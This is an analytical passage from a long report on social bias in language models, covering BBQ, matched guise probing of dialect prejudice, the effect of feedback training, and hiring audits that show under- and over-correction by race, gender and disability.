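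That is an over-correction by the standard of equal treatment, and it happened even though the prompt had asked the model to ignore race. Without that request, training reduced the bias against Black students but never eliminated it. The researchers note that some people would defend a preference for a historically disadvantaged group, but nobody had asked for one here. During training, the model moved from one bias through equal treatment to the opposite bias, so stopping a little earlier or later would have produced a different result.

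BBQ is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes it alongside tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to the company's previous models on bias and integrity.

A good BBQ result means that a model doesn't guess when a scenario leaves the answer open, and that it uses the evidence when there is some, even if the evidence contradicts a stereotype. If the Uber story adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, the right answer is the grandson. Both abilities are useful, but a capable model may well recognise what kind of test it is taking, because the questions make the groups explicit, offer "can't be determined" as an option, and have been public since 2021. We can infer little from the score about how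 a model treats someone whose group isn't mentioned.

### How matched guise probing works

In the 1960s, sociolinguists began to measure attitudes to accents with the matched guise technique. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or accents and then judge the speaker's character. Because the message is the same, any difference in their judgements should come from the way of speaking. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Their version, matched guise probing, has four steps:

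1. Take the same message in AAE and in standard American English. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into the same prompt, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Compare the two probabilities, and average the result over many pairs of tweets and several prompts.

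The result is called an association score:

score(word) = average of log [P(word | AAE version) / P(word | standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the standard version, the ratio is 2 and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE, a negative score more with standard English, and 0 means no difference. An average score of 0.15 corresponds to a probability about 16% higher after AAE.

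The main collection contains 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This second comparison is more realistic, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of subject matter. The two approaches gave similar results overall, so the researchers combined them.

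The prompts used to measure overt bias name a race and contain no tweet. The adjectives come from a series of American studies, published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which students chose the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. A follow-up in 2012 added ratings of how favourable each trait is, from −2 to 2. These ratings allow a comparison between a model's associations and the stereotypes Americans held at different times.

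Across 12 models, the covert stereotypes were closest to human stereotypes from 1933 and, on average, more negative than those. The five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

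Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and other departures from standard English, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could adequately explain the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future or "ain't" as a general negative, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

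Increasing model size did not solve the problem either. Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but stronger covert prejudice, even though they predicted African American English text better, which suggests that they understood the dialect better.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on it, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table gives the average favourability of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the strength of the stereotypes, where a higher number means a stronger association with African Americans or with AAE.

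| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names the race | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability when the prompt contains only dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength when the prompt names the race | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Stereotype strength when the prompt contains only dialect | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt measures clearly improved, but neither covert measure changed by more than chance could explain. The difference in favourability between overt and covert stereotypes grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points, almost entirely because the overt stereotypes became more favourable.

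This is close to what the mathematics predicts if raters notice overt prejudice but miss covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues describe the result as a model learning to hide its racism, but the numbers fit equally well with a simpler account in which raters corrected the associations they could see and gave no signal about the others.

The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to imitate example answers and updated the underlying base model. Any of these changes could have affected the stereotypes. The measurements varied a good deal from prompt to prompt, so a change in the covert results could also have gone undetected.

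### Training the same model with feedback

A stronger test is to measure the same associations in one base model before and after feedback training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B. They trained mainly on a public Anthropic dataset in which people had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO and two other methods, one of which was a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

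Before training, Llama covertly associated both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. A graph of association against favourability would be a flat line at 0 for a model that made no distinction between the dialects. Llama's graph was a curve, and its shape stayed similar after every kind of feedback training. Mistral began with a different curve, which also barely changed.

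After DPO on Llama, association scores from the translated tweets rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across adjectives. Nearly every adjective, flattering or insulting, became about 19% more likely after AAE relative to standard English. Because the shift was so uniform, it changed the average score but left the stereotype in place.

In the comparison of unrelated tweets, the average change was close to 0, but the standard deviation was 0.20, nearly as large as the 0.23 for prompts that named a race. So some covert associations changed, but not in a way that flattened the curve. The overt results are less reliable than the covert ones because they average over only a few ways to name a race, rather than thousands of tweets.

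Barnhart and colleagues trained for three rounds instead of one and tried two other preference datasets to see whether a different setup would work. They also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the training examples into AAE, in case the model needed more exposure to the dialect. Training on this text moved the scores somewhat further towards AAE than training on a mixture, but the overall pattern persisted. When Llama first learned from example answers, DPO changed its associations less, shifting them by about 0.05 or less.

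This is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because the before and after models share the same pretraining. But the training may have been weak. Even afterwards, the five adjectives that each model most associated with Black people in the overt test were unfavourable on average. The overt associations did not improve as much as they had in GPT-3.5, so a longer or better training run might have changed the covert associations too. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and their data contained no comparisons designed to reveal dialect prejudice.

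Barnhart and colleagues could partly check this with Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own version, which had far more post-training. Its curve for translated tweets was perhaps the flattest of all, but it lay entirely below 0, so almost all adjectives were more likely after standard English. They interpret this as a new bias in place of the old one, but it could also be another uniform shift. If "brilliant" and "stupid" both become less likely after AAE, the model may be giving more probability to words that aren't on the list.

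The experiment shows that general harmlessness training on the kind of data that is publicly available does not remove covert dialect bias as a side effect. It leaves open whether feedback aimed directly at dialect could do so.

### Judging two dialects side by side

Matched guise probing usually shows a model one text at a time, but recruiters, teachers and moderators often have to compare several. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested both situations with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They asked three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness, articulation and laziness.

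The researchers measured the difference between dialects with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets separately, the standard English version generally did better, but most effects were small or medium. The effect on articulation was among the largest, between 0.59 and 0.69 depending on the model. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.6 would mean the standard English tweet scored higher in about 73% of pairs. This is only a rough guide, because whole-number ratings produce many ties.

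The differences grew in side-by-side comparisons. DeepSeek-V3's effects were on average 52% larger than before, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 rose from eight of the 12 to 11. Llama and the GPT model also showed larger gaps on most traits, although other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects than the main version.

The test design may partly explain this result. The two tweets in a pair mean the same thing, so they differ almost only in dialect, and asking the model to rate both may lead it to look for a difference. Real job applications also differ in content, which could weaken the effect of dialect. Still, the result suggests that testing one text at a time can underestimate the bias of a system that ranks people.

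When Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the tweets as AAE or standard English, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model became more biased in the side-by-side test. They conclude that alignment training has not reduced overt dialect bias, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt stereotypes were far more positive than covert ones. With separate ratings, though, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were less biased when the tweets had labels, so the harmful effect of labels appears mainly in comparisons.

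Even then, the two studies may not contradict each other, because they use "overt" for different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and still showed the tweet. The features that trigger covert bias were therefore present in both of Kondapally and colleagues' conditions. Raters have probably seen many answers that insult Black people and few that insult AAE by name, so feedback training could easily have made models careful about insulting Black people but not about insulting AAE.

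The studies also asked different questions, with one measuring which words were likely to describe the speaker and the other asking for ratings of the tweet. A model may rate a tweet as unsophisticated because it is informal, and a label that says which tweet is in standard English draws attention to that informality. Such a rating would still be unfair if it affected someone's job application, but it is not the same as calling the writer stupid. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show the same models the same tweets with a race label, a dialect label and no label, and ask about both the text and the writer.

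Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on dialect directly, whereas the feedback training in the Llama experiments was general. They trained it to give the AAE version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. In the side-by-side test, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Asking the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording and varied from run to run. Direct training can thus change dialect bias, but here its effect did not carry over reliably from one way of asking to another.

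### From associations to decisions

Association scores matter only if the associations they measure also affect what a model does with people's writing. Few users ask an assistant to finish the sentence "A person who says this tends to be", and in a normal conversation they don't see the probability that the next word is "lazy".

Hofmann and colleagues had models make hypothetical decisions, including matching the writers of tweets to occupations. The models associated African American English (AAE) with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and Standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of an occupation's association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

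They also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English. The difference in convictions appeared in every model tested. The difference in death sentences did too, except in one of the smaller versions of T5.

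These numbers are disturbing, but the task is artificial. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, and a sensible assistant would decline to reach a verdict. The test doesn't allow refusals, because it only compares the probabilities of the possible verdicts. It shows which way a model leans when it has no relevant evidence, and the evidence in a real case might or might not outweigh that lean. The percentages also combine models with and without human feedback, so they don't show whether feedback made the decisions better or worse.

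Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on everyday decisions. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tested ten models in three housing situations: choosing a tenant, accepting a neighbour and picking a roommate. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured how strongly the models associated each variety with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

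The Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, which the earlier experiments could not do. AAE differs from standard American English in both the race it suggests and its prestige, so comparing the two cannot show whether a model responds to race or to prestige. Nigerian Standard English is a prestigious variety that suggests a Black speaker. If models penalise it as much as AAE, race is the more likely explanation. If they penalise only AAE and Pidgin, prestige is more likely. The experiment found that models can associate the dialects with different stereotypes, but like the earlier experiments, it measured associations with adjectives and not real decisions, such as a landlord's choice of tenant.

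Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work. A model's rating is one part of a larger process in which a person often makes the final decision, and nobody has tracked dialect bias through such a process from start to finish. A small bias might disappear when the model reads a full application, or it might decide close cases, where an employer is most likely to want a second opinion.

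Indirect tests also need access that outsiders often don't have. Matched guise probing requires the probabilities of specific words, which OpenAI's restrictions already made hard to obtain for GPT-4. The models in the before-and-after comparisons are several generations old. Developers report benchmark results for newer models, but these are not indirect tests if the benchmarks name the groups. Developers could run matched guise probing themselves, on the base model and again after each stage of training.

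The most informative test for the people affected would give a model a realistic task, such as ranking cover letters, and change only the dialect. It would have to let the model rate two candidates as equal, and it would record who gets the interview. Hiring audits are already close to this, but they usually signal the applicant's group with a name rather than dialect.

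## Hiring experiments and the problem of over-correction

Economists have long sent fictitious applications to employers to test for discrimination. Hiring audits of language models can therefore be compared with how people behave in the same situation, which isn't possible for most bias tests. Several of these audits have found models that favour women and Black candidates over otherwise identical men and White candidates. Researchers disagree about how common this is and whether post-training causes it, and people also disagree about whether it is a fault.

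### From fictitious CVs to language models

Paired audits, which change only the signal of group membership, come from field experiments on human employers. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs under distinctively White or Black names. About 9.7% of the applications with White names received a callback, a rate about 50% higher than the 6.5% for those with Black names.

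*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an audit of American employers, used the names Claire Haas and Colin Schneider for White applicants, Kiara Banks and Darius Jackson for Black applicants, and Adriana Hernandez and Diego Martinez for Hispanic applicants. Names can also suggest social class, education or citizenship, so these experiments measure how employers react to everything they infer from a name.

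Estimates of human discrimination vary widely. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) takes its main baseline from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments in several countries. Employers in those experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, while women received 4% more than men. But in an American experiment from 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies, the racial gap was only about 9%.

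### Women, Black candidates and disabled candidates

Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and nine base models, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data and turned them into CVs. Every CV had eight versions, which explicitly stated whether the candidate was male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. The model read two CVs and chose between them by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices.

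The two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so this is not a paired audit in the strict sense. A regression separates the influences:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = g × (difference in group) + weights × (differences in qualifications)

The equation also includes a term for the order of the CVs. The log discrimination ratio, g, is 0 if the group makes no difference, positive if the model favours the group, and negative if it penalises the group.

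For women, g was 0.119 in the post-trained models. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, the odds of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man were 1.13 to 1. The models therefore chose the woman 53% of the time and the man 47%, which Wang and colleagues report as selecting women 13% more often. An extra year of education had a weight of 0.122, so being a woman helped a candidate about as much as another year of study.

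| Comparison | Log discrimination ratio | Difference in selection | Share of choices won | Equivalent in education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | +0.119 | 13% more often | 53.0% | 1 year more |
| Black against White candidates | +0.079 | 8% more often | 52.0% | 8 months more |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | −0.066 | 6% less often | 48.3% | 6 months less |

All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The disability results varied more, and some models favoured disabled candidates. The preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations, and the penalty for disabled people was larger in occupations where more of them work.

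Compared with the human baseline, the models reversed the racial gap, enlarged the small advantage for women, and removed most of the disability penalty. This comparison is rough because the models had to pick one applicant, whereas a human employer can call back both or neither. The models were also told the applicants' race explicitly, while employers in most field experiments saw only a name.

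### What grew during post-training

To find out where these preferences come from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base models. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, that of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting values were tiny. A woman's share of choices against an identical man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, a Black candidate's share against an identical White candidate from 50.5% to 52.4%, and a disabled candidate's share fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

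Wang and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that post-training drives the group effects. However, the base models hardly responded to the CVs. An extra year of education raised a candidate's odds by about 2% in the base models and by about 10% after post-training. A model that picks almost at random can't discriminate much against anyone. Post-training may make it respond more strongly to everything in the CVs, including the lines about race, sex and disability.

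In the published results, the weights on all the qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%. Dividing each group effect by the weight on a year of education shows how much group membership mattered relative to merit.

| Group effect, in years of education | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of women | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Advantage of Black candidates | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 1.6 | 0.9 |

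Measured against education, the advantages of women and Black candidates barely changed, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. The advantages grew more when measured against other qualifications. Against grades, women's advantage grew by about 42% and Black candidates' by about 47%. But the disability penalty shrank relative to every qualification in the study, by between 25% and 44%. The base-model figures are also uncertain, because each is one very small number divided by another.

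The better measure depends on the question. A disabled applicant is harmed if the finished model picks them less often than an otherwise identical applicant, even if the base model chose nearly indiscriminately. The relative measure is more informative about what post-training teaches. It suggests that post-training mainly made the models' choices depend more on CVs, with some additional preference for women and Black candidates and no additional prejudice against disabled people.

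The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of raters' choices. Gadhia and colleagues examined OLMo 3 stage by stage and found that most of the shift towards female characters had already appeared after imitation training. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for these hiring decisions.

### Why disabled candidates fared differently

To find the reason, Wang and colleagues examined how the models weigh qualifications. After post-training, general skills counted for more in candidates from all three disadvantaged groups than in other candidates. At average qualifications, this added 0.140 to the log odds for a woman, 0.061 for a Black candidate and only 0.037 for a disabled candidate. Post-training also introduced an extra penalty for all three groups when a CV listed no work experience, and the penalty was largest for disabled people.

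These two patterns show that disabled candidates gained less than the others, but together they do not produce a penalty. Averaged over all candidates, the loss from missing experience was 0.015, less than the 0.037 gained from skills. The penalty comes from a general markdown of about 0.09 that applies regardless of qualifications, though this estimate is imprecise.

They then examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. Its imitation set has about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. Of these, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap between disability and the other two is wider in examples about how people see or treat a group, with 22% fewer examples for disability than for gender and 33% fewer than for race. Among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, there are 34% fewer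 for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

The researchers also changed a single label in a CV, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the model's internal numbers towards choosing that candidate. In the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted the final result by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. The three categories rank in the same order by the amount of text about how people treat each group.

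This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The safety examples are only about 5% of the imitation set, and the analysis left out the comparisons used in feedback training. With only three groups, the two rankings could easily match by chance. Across all 20 post-trained models, women gained more than Black candidates, although Olmo 3 had more text about the treatment of race than of gender. A direct test would add examples about disability, retrain the model and repeat the hiring experiment.

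Wang and colleagues suggest a further reason. Norms against race and sex discrimination mostly require employers to ignore those characteristics, while American disability law also requires them to make reasonable accommodations, which means taking the disability into account. Learning to ignore race therefore doesn't teach a model how to treat disability.

### Did the bias reverse after 2023?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit closer to the human experiments. They used about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs to create 24,024 pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They showed 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men's and women's names in 13 of the models.

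OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White candidate, in 443 it accepted only the Black one, and in the rest it treated both alike. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

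In OpenAI's series of models, the racial gap shifted from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first replaced the prejudice in human text with the opposite preference, then improved enough to remove both.

But the first part of this account depends on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model was also unusual in accepting 91% of candidates, while the others accepted between 13% and 81%. It had already been trained with feedback, so its results do not show what a model does without such training. Other studies from 2023 did not find the same bias. Gao and colleagues cite one that detected no racial or gender bias in a small number of models, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, cite another that found favouritism towards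 women and minorities.

The later models don't move steadily towards neutrality either. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black names, at 1.60 points. The results support the narrower conclusion that a preference for White names is not inevitable in a model trained on human text.

The size of these gaps also depends on how they are measured. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points they cite for the large American companies. But the model's acceptance rate was 91%, so White names had only about a 2% better chance of an interview, compared with 50% in the 2004 experiment. The gap looks larger when measured by rejections, since the model rejected roughly 10% of Black names and 8% of White ones. The largest gap in the audit was in Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28% of women and 22%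 of men, a bigger preference for women than the average in Wang and colleagues' study.

### Audits with no gap, or the opposite one

Other audits from 2026 detected no preference. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The files differed only in the person's name. The models rated each person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

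In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the range of uncertainty excluded a gap as large as one point. Ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names on the five-point scale, which could be a very small real preference. The experiment could not exclude moderate differences in how models rank borrowers or patients.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, likewise found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. They also submitted the same unchanged CVs seven times. On average, a single run left out 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist of five, and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. That much noise could easily mask a small bias. The noise is also unfair in itself, since an applicant's chances depend partly on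 which run the employer happens to use.

Two more audits found penalties for women, and one also found penalties for non-White candidates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work histories. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored lower when the advert used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and non-White candidates scored much lower when it included the phrase "seamless cultural fit".

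| Audit | Group signal | What the model did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated outright | Chose one of two candidates | Favoured women and Black candidates, penalised disabled ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Answered yes or no | One older model favoured White and male names; most later ones leaned the other way or showed no gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rated, decided or ranked | No significant gap |
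| Ul Haq and colleagues | Name or stated outright | Scored CVs | No significant gap in two GPT-6 models |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and descriptions | Estimated a salary | Higher estimates for men |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated outright | Rated the fit with a job | Penalties that depended on the advert's wording |

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, but the same model can also lean in opposite directions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to invite women than men. When Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter, it estimated pay $899 higher for the male version of a CV. A model might learn not to turn women away and still reproduce the pay gap in its training text. That would fit the idea that training corrects the decisions people watch most closely, but neither study tested this.

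Keita and colleagues also varied the wording of the CVs, describing men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because real references often do so. They then used the same descriptions in the male and female versions of 300 CVs. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four when the prompt told the model to act as a senior expert. Where there was a clear effect, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

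Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed the advert instead of the CV. In their main gender test, the adverts with "competitive" language were for jobs such as regional director, and those with "supportive" language were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The result therefore mixes the effect of wording with stereotypes about occupations. Their race test is cleaner because both versions of each advert had the same job title.

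Forcing a model to choose between candidates can make it look biased when it may not be. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models pairs of almost identical CVs, which differed in community activities and interests that hinted at the candidate's background. When the models had to pick a winner, the ratio of selection rates in comparisons with an Anglo-Australian candidate was 0.39. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. However, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases. When the models scored candidates from 0 to 100, the scores differed between groups by less than 0.13 points.

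Wang and colleagues also made the models choose one candidate, but they put the CVs in random order and found no significant effect of position. Their candidates also differed in real qualifications, which gave the models another basis for choosing. Even so, when two candidates were about equally good, the models may have used the stated group to break the tie. If the models had been free to answer "equal", the 53–47 split between women and men might have been smaller.

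Allowing ties creates a different problem, because models can identify the request as a test. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave equal ranks to every set of identical applications, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers gave the applicants different qualifications, which made the comparison less obvious, only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test. An applicant's position in the list then affected the ranking at least as much as any group difference they measured.

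Results may also depend on how the candidate's group is signalled. A model may not associate a name with any group, or may respond to the social class it suggests, whereas a line stating the candidate's race is explicit. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found clear preferences and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. However, explicit labels do not always help the disadvantaged group. Kitahara and Yamaguchi identified them as the main cause of the penalties in their small models. Adding realistic detail can also produce gaps, which reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates in an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues.

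### Over-correction outside hiring

Similar asymmetries appear in other tasks. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), Fulgu and Capraro asked OpenAI's models to imagine the writer of a childish sentence, such as one about a favourite Superman figure or a favourite doll. GPT-4o attributed about 25% of the masculine sentences to girls but only about 3% of the feminine ones to boys. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that feedback training caused this difference, because efforts to include women in masculine roles have gone further than efforts to include men in feminine ones, but they did not compare the models with their base versions.

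*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer models. Two showed the same asymmetry, three showed the opposite one, and five, including GPT-5.5, showed none. In a second test, the models rated how acceptable it would be to abuse a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six rated abusing the man as more acceptable. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 gave abusing the man an average of 6.1 and abusing the woman 1.0.

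Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, found a more consistent difference with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour told by the person responsible. Each account has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". In conflicts between partners, ten models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. In public conflicts, the difference was 6 points. The partner's gender also changed between versions of the partner conflicts, so the models may have been reacting to the victim's gender as well as the wrongdoer's.

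Si and colleagues also tested a small Qwen3 model before and after post-training. In conflicts between partners, the gap in full blame between men and women grew from 7.5 to 23.6 points, which looks like over-correction. But in public conflicts, it shrank from 9.9 to 1.5 points. The base model was already harsher on men by this measure, so human text is a likely source of at least part of the pattern. Bolzoni and Capraro note a similar pattern in experiments on people, where participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. So a model that favours women has not necessarily been over-corrected.

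### Breach of equal treatment or counterweight?

Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure. On this view, an applicant has a right to a decision that doesn't depend on race or sex, and a White man who loses an interview because of his name has the same complaint as a Black woman who loses one because of hers, even though other employers favour people like him. He can't easily find out why he was rejected, and neither can the applicants whom a California court has allowed to pursue claims of bias against the software company Workday.

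The opposing argument is that the model is only one step in a labour market that already discriminates. If people later in the process mark down Black applicants, a strictly neutral model leaves that disadvantage in place, while a small tilt towards those applicants brings the final outcome closer to equal. Those who hold this view judge the whole process rather than each step.

Rough arithmetic shows that this argument works only for some groups. Suppose a model screens applications first, a human employer then chooses among those that pass, and the average effects from Wang and colleagues' study multiply. The model's 8% preference for Black candidates would reduce their overall disadvantage from 32% to about 27%. It would almost cancel the 9% human gap at the large American companies. Women already receive more positive responses than men on average, and the model's preference for them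 would increase their advantage from 4% to about 17%. For disabled people, the model would increase the disadvantage from 41% to about 45%.

So the counterweight argument has some force for race, little for gender on these averages, and none for disability. It also depends on people judging candidates independently of the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 participants followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time. If employers mostly accept the model's choice, the model's tilt has little human bias to offset and becomes the main source of unequal treatment.

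Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, whereas a popular model would bring the same preference to every company that uses it. That preference would create an imbalance at a fair employer and be too small to offset the bias at a strongly prejudiced one. A deliberate remedy could take such differences into account, and someone would be responsible for deciding its size. No one appears to have made that decision for these models. Claude 3 Haiku favored women by almost six percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no preference for them, so the correction an applicant receives depends on which model the employer uses.

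## The raters and the reward models

Nobody appears to have decided how far these corrections should go, so their size must be set by the training itself. It depends on the people who compare the answers, the written rules they follow, and the reward models that turn their choices into scores. Developers publish a good deal about the rules but much less about the people or the scores.

### Who the raters are

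Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT still gives one of the fullest descriptions of raters. OpenAI sent its contractors an optional survey, and 19 answered. About half were men, about three-quarters were under 35, and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Two of the 19 identified as Black. OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for how well they recognised sensitive content in a screening test. Its researchers acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the models.

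Few developers disclose that much. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that little is known about who labels most of the data behind reward models, beyond what appears in the documentation of some open datasets, a few technical reports and general surveys of crowd workers. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found that only Anthropic reported testing for bias on a held-out set of preference comparisons.

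The raters' background probably matters most when recognising prejudice takes local knowledge. For example, a rater who has never met a speaker of African American English may mistake a grammatical sentence in that dialect for careless writing.

### What the written rules say

Raters also work from instructions. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors that a harmless answer does not denigrate members of certain groups or use biased language against them, and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow included one against stereotypes. OpenAI now publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it planned to use the document to guide researchers and the people who supply feedback.

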